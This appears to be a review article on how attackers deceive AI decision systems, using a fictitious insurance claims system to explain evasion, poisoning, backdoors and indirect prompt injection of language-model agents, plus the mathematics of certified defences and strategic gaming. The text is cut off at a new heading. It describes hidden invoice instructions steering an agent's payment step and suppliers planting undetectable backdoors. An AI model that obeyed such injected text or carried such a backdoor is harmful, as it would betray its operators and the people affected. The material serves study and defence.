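# How Attackers Deceive AI Decision Systems: Attacks on Data, Workflow and Decision Logic, and How Often They Succeed

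## How an attacker can deceive an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that turns data into a classification, a score, a choice or an action with little or no human review. Examples include spam filters, face-recognition gates, driver-assistance software and programs that approve insurance claims. The system's operator is the person or organisation whose intent it should carry out. People who would gain from a wrong decision can often cause one without breaking into any computer, by supplying data that the system accepts and handles badly. Computer scientists call the study of such attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

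Most of these systems contain at least one trained model, a program that gets its behaviour from statistical patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. This reliance on data gives attackers openings that conventional software lacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such openings at every stage of a model's life, from design and training to daily use (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

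### A claims system, step by step

A motor insurer might ask customers to upload photographs of a damaged car and an invoice from a garage. An image model estimates the damage. A language model, a program that produces text in response to text, reads the invoice and writes a summary of the claim. A rule then compares the estimate and a fraud score with fixed limits. If both are below their limits, a payment program transfers the money. Otherwise, the claim goes to a human adjuster.

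The insurer is fictitious, but the parts of its claims system exist. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, a software vendor's account of its own product, describes a screening system for one insurer that combines image analysis, text recognition and language-model reasoning. NICB's *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, from a US industry body that fights insurance crime, repeats a projection, not a measured figure, that 70% of standard claims would pass with little or no human intervention by 2025.

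The insurer first collects old claims and the decisions that adjusters made on them. Every photograph in this archive came from a claimant, so a claimant can place material in it, but usually cannot choose the label, because an adjuster decides whether the photograph is recorded as severe damage or as a refused claim. If the insurer also uses pictures from the web, more people can contribute material. Publishers of large training sets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assumes a typical system in which data from daily operation is used for periodic retraining. In the claims system, a forged claim that passes this year would become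 an example of a good claim for next year's model.

Few outsiders can interfere with a model's training, but developers commonly build on a model that someone else has already trained, and a hostile supplier can plant behaviour in it. In some of the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, such behaviour survived the customer's own further training. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, mentions more than 100 malicious models found on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. Those files ran hostile code when loaded, which is ordinary computer intrusion and not deception of a model, but an attacker could distribute a poisoned model the same way.

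The claimant controls nearly everything the system receives: the car, the camera angle, the image file and the invoice. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*, relaying The Guardian's account of fraud data from the insurer Aviva, describes fraudsters who use AI tools to fake accident scenes, alter documents and exaggerate damage. Most such forgeries would fool a person too. The term "adversarial example" is narrower and means an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, often without a human viewer noticing the change. The claimant can also put a sentence in the invoice that a language model may treat as an instruction.

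A claimant can profit at the decision step without falsifying any evidence. If claimants work out from payments and refusals the amount below which no adjuster reviews a claim, they can keep their claims below it. Changing the limit itself, or adding an exception to the rule, requires access that an outsider does not normally have.

Finally, the system makes a payment, writes to the customer, updates a record or passes a summary to the adjuster. A language model that carries out these steps with tools, such as e-mail and a payment program, is called an agent. An agent feeds the result of each step back into its own input, so hostile text in the invoice can still influence the payment. The adjuster may not catch the attack either, because an adjuster who approves claims from the summary without opening the invoice relies on a summary that the hostile text may have shaped.

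### Three working headings and the usual terms

These openings can be sorted under three working headings, which are not a standard taxonomy. A data-channel attack deceives the system through what it learns from or reads, including training data, sensor signals, files and web pages. A workflow attack deceives it through the steps that link components, including retrieval, memory, tools, hand-overs and approvals. A logic attack exploits or alters the decision rule itself. The headings overlap. For example, an invoice with hidden instructions arrives through the data channel and does its harm in the workflow.

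Researchers more often use four other terms. Evasion means altering an input to a finished model so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and it usually relies on adversarial examples. Poisoning means planting data that a model will learn from or that a system will later retrieve. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker in a photograph. To plant a backdoor through data, the attacker has to control some of the training data and later an input. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other class of attack that needs both.

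Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. It works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old type of attack on databases. The injection is indirect when the text comes from third-party content rather than the user. An insurer's employee who asks a language model to summarise a claimant's invoice is exposed to indirect injection.

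| Working heading | In the claims system | Usual term in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data channel | Planted claims in the archive distort later estimates | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning |
| Data channel | Planted claims teach the model to pass any photograph with a certain mark | Backdoor poisoning |
| Data channel | A slightly altered photograph changes the damage estimate | Evasion |
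| Data channel and workflow | The language model obeys a sentence in an invoice | Indirect prompt injection |
| Workflow | A planted document sits in the files that the system consults | Knowledge base poisoning, a technique of indirect prompt injection |
| Workflow | An adjuster approves a claim on the strength of a false summary | Misaligned outputs; no class for the approval itself |
| Logic (exploiting) | A claimant sizes the claim to fit the limit | Evasion if the model learned the limit; no class if a person wrote it |
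| Logic (altering) | A supplier changes the model's parameters | Model poisoning |

The taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, first separates predictive systems, which classify or score, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It is thorough but somewhat repetitive. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that model poisoning has three different identifiers, and that indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" are the same attacks listed under different objectives. They prefer to sort attacks into eleven types by technique alone. Studies therefore do not always use the same terms.

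The term "logic attack" can refer to two different things. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) uses "logic-based attack" to mean altering a system's internal logic. In its example, an attacker rewrites a delivery drone's program so that the drone drops its parcel wherever its camera shows a particular person, and otherwise behaves as before. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who exploit weak decision logic and weak input checks to steer an agent without altering it. Anyone who can file a claim can try to exploit a rule, but altering a rule requires access to the program, so evidence about how often one kind of attack succeeds is little help in estimating the other's success rate.

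### From spam filters to agents

Much of the early work concerned spam filters. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combines the counts into a probability that a new message is spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a Bayesian filter called POPFile, gave a talk on how to beat one at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls trying two methods. The first, adding random words to a short spam, failed because the filter let through only 0.04% of the messages. In the second, a remote image in each message reported whether it had arrived, and he trained another filter (the "evil" one, in a BBC account excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004)) on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could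 get spam past the filter. He judged the attack impractical, and switching off remote images defeats it, but it countered the 2002 argument of Paul Graham, a leading advocate of Bayesian filters, that spammers could never learn which words looked innocent to a given recipient. Both methods were called "Bayesian poisoning", although they would now be classed as evasion. Poisoning in the current sense, which alters the training data, followed in 2004, when Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of its spam verdicts that were correct fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. By 2008 another paper claimed that controlling 1% of the training messages could make the filter SpamBayes useless. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, shared the abstract and said he had not seen spammers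 use such attacks.

Researchers turned to deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, from 2013, after two groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that reverse a model's answer. The field grew quickly, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Language-model agents then changed the skill an attacker needs. Researchers had typically used optimisation to fool image models, but a few sentences in ordinary language may be enough to misdirect an agent that reads web pages and e-mail. This is the idea behind indirect prompt injection.

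### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Graham-Cumming's two methods targeted the same filter but differed in what the sender could learn. Security researchers record such differences in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on availability, which stop a system from working for others; attacks on integrity, which make it produce results that suit the attacker; and attacks on privacy, which extract information. For generative systems, they add misuse, in which the attacker removes restrictions set by the owner. A claimant who wants money for an undamaged car attacks the integrity of an insurer's system, while a competitor who floods the insurer with false alarms attacks its availability and may not need any particular claim to succeed.

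An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real claimants are in that position, but researchers test it because it shows the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between and might know the model's design but not its parameters.

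The attacker's access to the system matters as much. Some services return a confidence score with every answer, which lets an attacker see whether a change to the input helped. Others return only the decision, as the claims system does when it pays or refuses a claim. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That many queries are easy to send to an online image service, but a policyholder would have to submit each one as a claim. The attacker may be able to avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model, crafting the photograph to fool it and submitting only the finished photograph, since adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others.

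A threat model should also state whether the attacker knows the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the target's defence, and defences that looked strong against standard attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones. The strongest defence is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. The guarantee does not apply beyond that limit, so a certificate for small changes to the pixels of a photograph does not cover a photograph of a different car.

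Smith and Ingram question how realistic the usual threat models are. They argue that much academic work leaves out operating conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. They also argue that an intruder who already has network access often has easier ways to corrupt an AI component than calculating an adversarial example. Their argument applies mainly to white-box attacks and gives an insurer no protection against a claimant who edits an invoice.

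### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack meets its stated goal. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the term usually means the share of attempts, but that its definition varies between studies.

An attack's success rate can vary widely depending on what counts as success and whether it is measured per attempt or per target. Suppose a fraud ring submits 1,000 altered photographs against 50 policies. The image model accepts 30 of them, spread over 25 policies, and adjusters later stop 20 of the 30. The ring has fooled the model on 3% of attempts and at least once on 50% of policies, but has been paid on 1% of attempts.

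In a 2006 spam experiment, Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 one-word spam messages to a filter that retrained itself on its own decisions, in order to dilute the weight of every other spam word. Afterwards, 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages got through, whereas the untouched filter had missed about seven. Those 101 messages were 3% of the ones the spammer wanted to deliver and 0.03% of all the messages the spammer had to send.

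An attacker's chance of at least one success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an insurer may block an account after the third odd claim, and a trick that worked once may work again immediately. Even so, the success rate for single attempts is a different measure from the rate of at least one success in many attempts.

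Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two attack success rates can be compared. They imagine one attack that succeeds 65% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time, and liken them to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The comparison would be invalid if the first figure measured survival at two years and the second at three. They argue that published attack success rates are often mismatched in the same way.

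A formal threat model has three parts: a criterion s for success, a distribution D of goals the attacker might pursue, and conditions C such as resources and information. Together these define a true probability of success, which the published rate only estimates. The estimate also relies on a judge J, a person or program that labels each outcome and stands in for the criterion s. The judge's errors can bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. For example, if an attack works 5 times in 100, and the judge recognises all five but also counts a tenth of the failures as successes, the published rate will be about 14.5%.

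One test sent 100 harmful requests to a chatbot while varying the randomness of its answers. As randomness increased, the average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the odds for individual requests became much more varied. Without randomness, a given request either always works or never does, so repeating it gains nothing, but with some randomness a request that fails once may work later if the attacker keeps asking. A high success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker has found many weaknesses, since many of the successes may repeat one trick that a single fix would stop.

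Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026), a survey by a company that sells fraud detection to insurers, found that 36% of consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 99% of insurers in the same survey said they had encountered manipulated documentation. It also reports that 58% were very confident they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, and 32% were very confident they could identify deepfakes. eWeek adds that the value of the motor fraud Aviva detected rose by 39%. These figures measure willingness, exposure, confidence and detected fraud, and none of them includes forged claims that insurers paid without suspicion.

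Each kind of evidence about these attacks is incomplete in a different way. A theorem can establish whether an attack must exist under stated assumptions, but not whether anyone will attempt it. Laboratory and physical experiments show that an attack works under conditions the experimenters chose. Red-team tests, in which hired or volunteer attackers try to break a system, are closer to an attack by a determined opponent, but their results depend on the team's skill and time. Measurements of deployed systems count only the real attempts that a detector catches. Incident reports prove that an attack happened and caused harm, but they do not show how many others failed or went unnoticed. Surveys cover what practitioners have encountered and what they fear.

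## What mathematics shows about crafted inputs, poisoned data and gamed rules

Mathematical work on these attacks assumes a limit on the attacker, such as how much they can change an image or how many training examples they can plant, and derives what must follow. The results apply to every system that meets the assumptions, including systems nobody has attacked yet.

### Why small changes can reverse an answer

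Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, one of the two groups that reported adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change that makes a model give an image a chosen wrong label. They measured a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see.

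In a test on handwritten digits, the direction of a change to the image mattered far more than its size. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right after random noise had made them barely readable, but it got none right after changes about one-sixteenth as strong that were computed to fool it. An operator who tests a model with random noise therefore learns little about how it will perform against an attacker.

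Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets", rare regions that random sampling almost never hits. They also found that some examples fooled networks trained on separate images, which is hard to explain if each pocket is an accident of one training run. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which reviews the competing explanations, reports that later work found adversarial examples in dense regions, not at isolated points.

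Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative one. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

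A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the score, each pixel adds 0.0001 and the score rises by 1. If the model labels an image "severe damage" whenever the score is above zero, an image that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6 and receives that label. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out and, for weights of similar size, typically move the score by about 0.01.

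The possible shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even when each change is too small to notice. The scores of genuine images may also grow with the number of inputs, so the larger shift alone does not prove that larger images are more fragile.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are built from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. To attack one, they used the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the direction in which a change to each pixel increases the model's error, and their "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The method needs only one gradient calculation, and they took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for the linear explanation. The explanation also accounts for why inputs crafted to fool one model can fool another, since models trained for the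 same task may learn similar weights.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed a rival view and described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's central assumption by calculating exactly where a network behaves linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version. If the explanation were right, both images should lie in the same linear region, but the line between them crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction. The arithmetic remains exact for linear models, but it is at best an incomplete account of deep networks.

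In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look to the data for the cause of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Training for accuracy rewards only usefulness, so a model will pick up any predictive pattern, including ones that people cannot see and that a tiny change can reverse.

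In one experiment, researchers altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, so that an ordinary model assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

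Some of that accuracy could have come from faint traces of visible features. A stricter version of the experiment always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so that anything the model learned from visible shapes would lower its score. The model still got 43.7% right. This is strong evidence that standard image collections contain useful patterns that people cannot see.

Such patterns may not cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether patterns extracted from models trained on labelled images are real features.

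If adversarial examples came only from too little data or careless training, an operator should be able to remove them with more data or better training. If they come from patterns that help the model predict, removing those patterns may reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues constructed one mathematical setting with this trade-off, and a similar one in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only if its developer explicitly trains it for robustness.

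### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to reduce the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, a developer alternates between the two, computing adversarial versions of a batch of images and then adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss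 on them.

The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attempt at the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back to the nearest point in the permitted set whenever a step leaves it.

If the true worst loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the model. That loss is hard to find because, as the image is changed, the loss rises to many separate peaks, and gradient methods are not guaranteed to reach the highest one. Mądry and colleagues investigated by experiment, starting their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their guarantee therefore depends on the search having found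 the worst loss, which nobody has proved.

They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Even then, their best CIFAR-10 model classified only 46% of images correctly against the strongest attacks they tried. The result also depends on S, which they limited to a small maximum change to each pixel. They left broader notions of similarity to future work, so the objective does not penalise failures on rotated images or on scenes with an added object.

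### What a certificate covers

A certificate does not depend on how thoroughly anyone has searched for attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain one for an image classifier of any design. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier.

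Suppose the original classifier labels a share pA of the noisy copies with the leading answer A, and a share pB with the runner-up B. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so A's share cannot drop far.

How far A's share can drop depends on which images the original classifier labels A. The proof assumes the worst arrangement for the defender, in which a flat boundary separates A from the other answers and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. With only two possible answers, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A change of length d moves the centre d/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary. A keeps its majority as long as the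 centre has not reached the boundary, which means d must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two answers, A has to stay ahead of B, and the safe radius becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64. No change shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the original classifier, because any change longer than R would alter the answer for some classifier with the same shares.

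An operator who receives an altered photograph can calculate the radius around it within which the system's answer stays the same. This calculation does not require the original, which the operator does not have. If the original lies within that radius, it would have received the same answer.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This was slow, taking 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Wider protection requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. The table gives their best certified results on ImageNet, with the conversion to pixel values rounded.

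| Certified radius | Equivalent change to 100 pixel values, out of 255 | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 each | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 25 each | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 51 each | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 76 each | 12% | 44% |

These figures give an upper limit on the attack success rate per image. At radius 0.5, the smoothed classifier gets 67% of images right without an attack and at least 49% right under any attack within that radius. An attacker can therefore spoil at most 18 of every 100 answers, and may spoil fewer, because some uncertified answers may also withstand attack.

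The ceiling applies only to short changes. A radius of 0.64, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 photograph, allows a change of less than half a brightness level per value. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that changes each colour value by 100 levels has a length of about 34, more than fifty times the radius. The certificate does not apply to a sentence that a language model reads as an instruction, because distance between pixel values does not measure a change in wording. A certificate also does not mean that the answer is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a scratch for severe damage, it may do so for every image within the radius.

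### Limiting poisoned data by a vote

A certificate for training data covers attacks up to a certain number of planted examples, rather than up to a certain size of change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on that example's content, so an attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one group and the model trained on it.

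Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 31 votes for the leading answer, 12 for the runner-up and seven for other answers. At worst, each planted example moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. After nine planted examples, the leader still wins by 22 votes to 21, but a tenth could change the result. The certificate, which is the number of planted examples the answer is guaranteed to withstand, is half the difference between the two original counts, rounded down after an allowance for ties.

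It holds whatever the planted examples look like and however cleverly the attacker designed them. But it is measured in additions and removals, and altering an existing example counts as one of each, because the altered version may land in a different group. The same 31 to 12 vote therefore withstands nine added examples but only four altered ones.

The protection reduces accuracy because each model learns from a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained 50 models on about 1,000 images each. Without any attack, the vote was right on 70.16% of test images. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and could withstand at least nine additions or removals (the median certificate), equal to 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the median certificate to five, because models trained on 200 images each agreed less often. On the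 much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.85% accuracy and a median certificate of 448.

A stronger version is possible if the attacker can change labels but not images, because each model can then learn from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10, the vote for the median image withstood 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89.02%. This version would not help the motor insurer, because claimants supply the photographs.

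Adding models helps only while each still has enough data to learn the task. If a model needs n examples, a training set of N examples supports at most N/n models, and an attacker who corrupts half of those models can win the vote. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can beat partitioning and voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the voting models learn from as little data as possible. A much larger certificate would then require models that learn from fewer examples.

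The vote also protects against backdoors that an attacker plants through data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) limits this protection to triggers that do not work on models trained without poisoned data. A trigger that does work on such models is an adversarial example, which the attacker can use without poisoning anything.

### Backdoors that no test can find

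Partitioning requires the operator to control the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept aside, but a dishonest supplier could still build in a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The supplier could then sell this service to applicants.

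Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can escape every practical test, in two senses that depend on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the supplier can put a backdoor into any model by using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether a few minor digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if they do. The supplier can sign any application, but for anyone without the key, finding even one application on which the clean and altered models disagree would amount to forging a signature. Even someone with many working backdoored applications cannot produce a new one.

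A bank that can read the model's code might notice the signature check. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger but narrower result, which covers Random Fourier Features, a training method that draws part of the model at random and fits the rest to data. The supplier runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to all its parameters and training data, could also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. They could then solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. A similar proof covers a simple network with one hidden layer and rests on a different hardness assumption.

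Both results depend on widely used but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and the stronger one does not cover the deep networks in common use. Within those limits, they imply that a supplier could undermine even a training method that left no adversarial examples, if one were invented. If the supplier could backdoor that method undetectably, it could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish that model from the robust one.

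The bank may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways:

- The supplier could prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers that it did not choose. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange if the bank also relies on the supplier's expertise.
- The bank could train the delivered model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
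- The bank could add noise to each application, much as in randomised smoothing. This works if the bank knows how large a change the backdoor needs. A supplier who knows the noise in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

For some tasks, the bank can avoid running the model on the suspicious input. Suppose the correct score is the sum of each input times a fixed weight. The bank picks a random vector r, runs the model on x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second score from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so a backdoor hidden at x has no effect as long as the model is accurate on nearly all random inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) extends this idea to methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them. These methods require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial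 function, which operators can rarely assume for photographs or language.

An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position than a supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the model gets its rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker can install the rule only if the training process learns it from those examples. A defender with as many examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, could run the same process and learn the same rule. If no efficient process can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it this way.

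Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters are consistent with the proof. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance level when the rule instead depended on a key as hard to recover as those in some cryptographic systems.

The proof assumes a defender who can inspect the whole model and has already collected representative triggers, for example from an investigation after an attack. A bank that has never caught a backdoored application would have no such triggers. The proof covers only reconstructing the hidden rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or removing its effect. It also does not cover attackers who write directly to the model's parameters or choose its random numbers, so it does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

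### Applicants who adapt to the rule

A loan applicant can game a lender's rule without a backdoor if the rule is simple enough. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which sets a rule, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can change the information the Jury receives, at a cost. The Jury wants to classify Contestants as they were before the change. The Contestant wants a favourable result and changes the information only if the benefit exceeds the cost.

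Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, which is the correct standard if nobody cheats. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and each faked point reduces that benefit by 0.02, so faking up to 50 points is worthwhile. Applicants with true scores between 550 and 600 fake the difference and get loans the lender did not intend to give.

The lender can anticipate this and raise the cutoff to 650. An applicant with a true score of 590 would now have to fake 60 points at a cost of 1.2, which is more than the loan is worth. Applicants with true scores from 600 to 649 can still reach the new cutoff, but only by faking.

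| True score | Cutoff of 600 | Cutoff of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | Refused | Refused |
| 550 to 599 | Approved after faking | Refused |
| 600 to 649, honest | Approved | Refused |
| 600 to 649, willing to fake | Approved without faking | Approved after faking, at a cost of up to 1 |
| 650 or more | Approved | Approved |

If every qualified applicant below 650 fakes, the higher cutoff gives the lender exactly the decisions it wanted, but those applicants bear the cost. One with a true score of 640 pays 0.2 for an approval that used to be free, and one who refuses to lie gets no loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2018) studies this side effect and defines "social burden" as the cost that qualified people must bear to get the decision they deserve. If true scores are spread evenly between 600 and 650, the burden in that range averages 0.5 per person, or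 half the value of the loan.

The burden is also unequal if some people find it harder to change their scores. If each point costs one group 0.04 instead of 0.02, its members can afford to raise their scores by only 25 points. Those with true scores from 600 to 624 lose their loans even if they are willing to fake. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) credits Hu and colleagues with showing how a classifier can burden groups unequally, and proposes a training method that lets the operator give up some accuracy to improve applicants' outcomes.

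A lender with one score and a known cost can find the best cutoff by hand. Hardt and colleagues proved that with many attributes and arbitrary costs, finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also found efficient, nearly optimal methods for "separable" costs, where the cost is roughly a value for the faked profile minus a value for the true one, as in the loan example. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is impossible in polynomial time unless P = PLS, an equality that would overturn common beliefs about which search problems are hard. An operator with a complicated rule may therefore have no practical way to work out the best response to gaming.

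*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds a second way to deter faking besides raising the cutoff, which is the risk of an audit. Suppose the lender checks one application in ten, and a caught faker gets no loan and pays a penalty worth 2. Faking d points then brings an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.02d, which is positive only below 35 points. A cutoff of 635 is now enough to deter unqualified applicants, and honest applicants with scores from 635 to 649 keep their loans. With a penalty of 9, faking never brings an expected gain, and the cutoff can return to 600. The calculation assumes that audits never accuse an honest applicant and that the lender can collect the penalty.

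All these calculations assume a motive to cheat. The lender supplies the value of a loan and the cost of faking a point on the score, and the model calculates who would gain from lying. It cannot predict whether those people know the cutoff, have the means to change their scores or are willing to commit fraud. Proofs about crafted images and backdoors contain even less about motive, because they cover everything an attacker could do within a set limit.

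## Laboratory experiments on classifiers and game-playing programs

In a laboratory experiment, a researcher attacks a model and counts how often the attack works. For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and limit how much the attacker may change each image.

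### How an experimenter searches for an adversarial example

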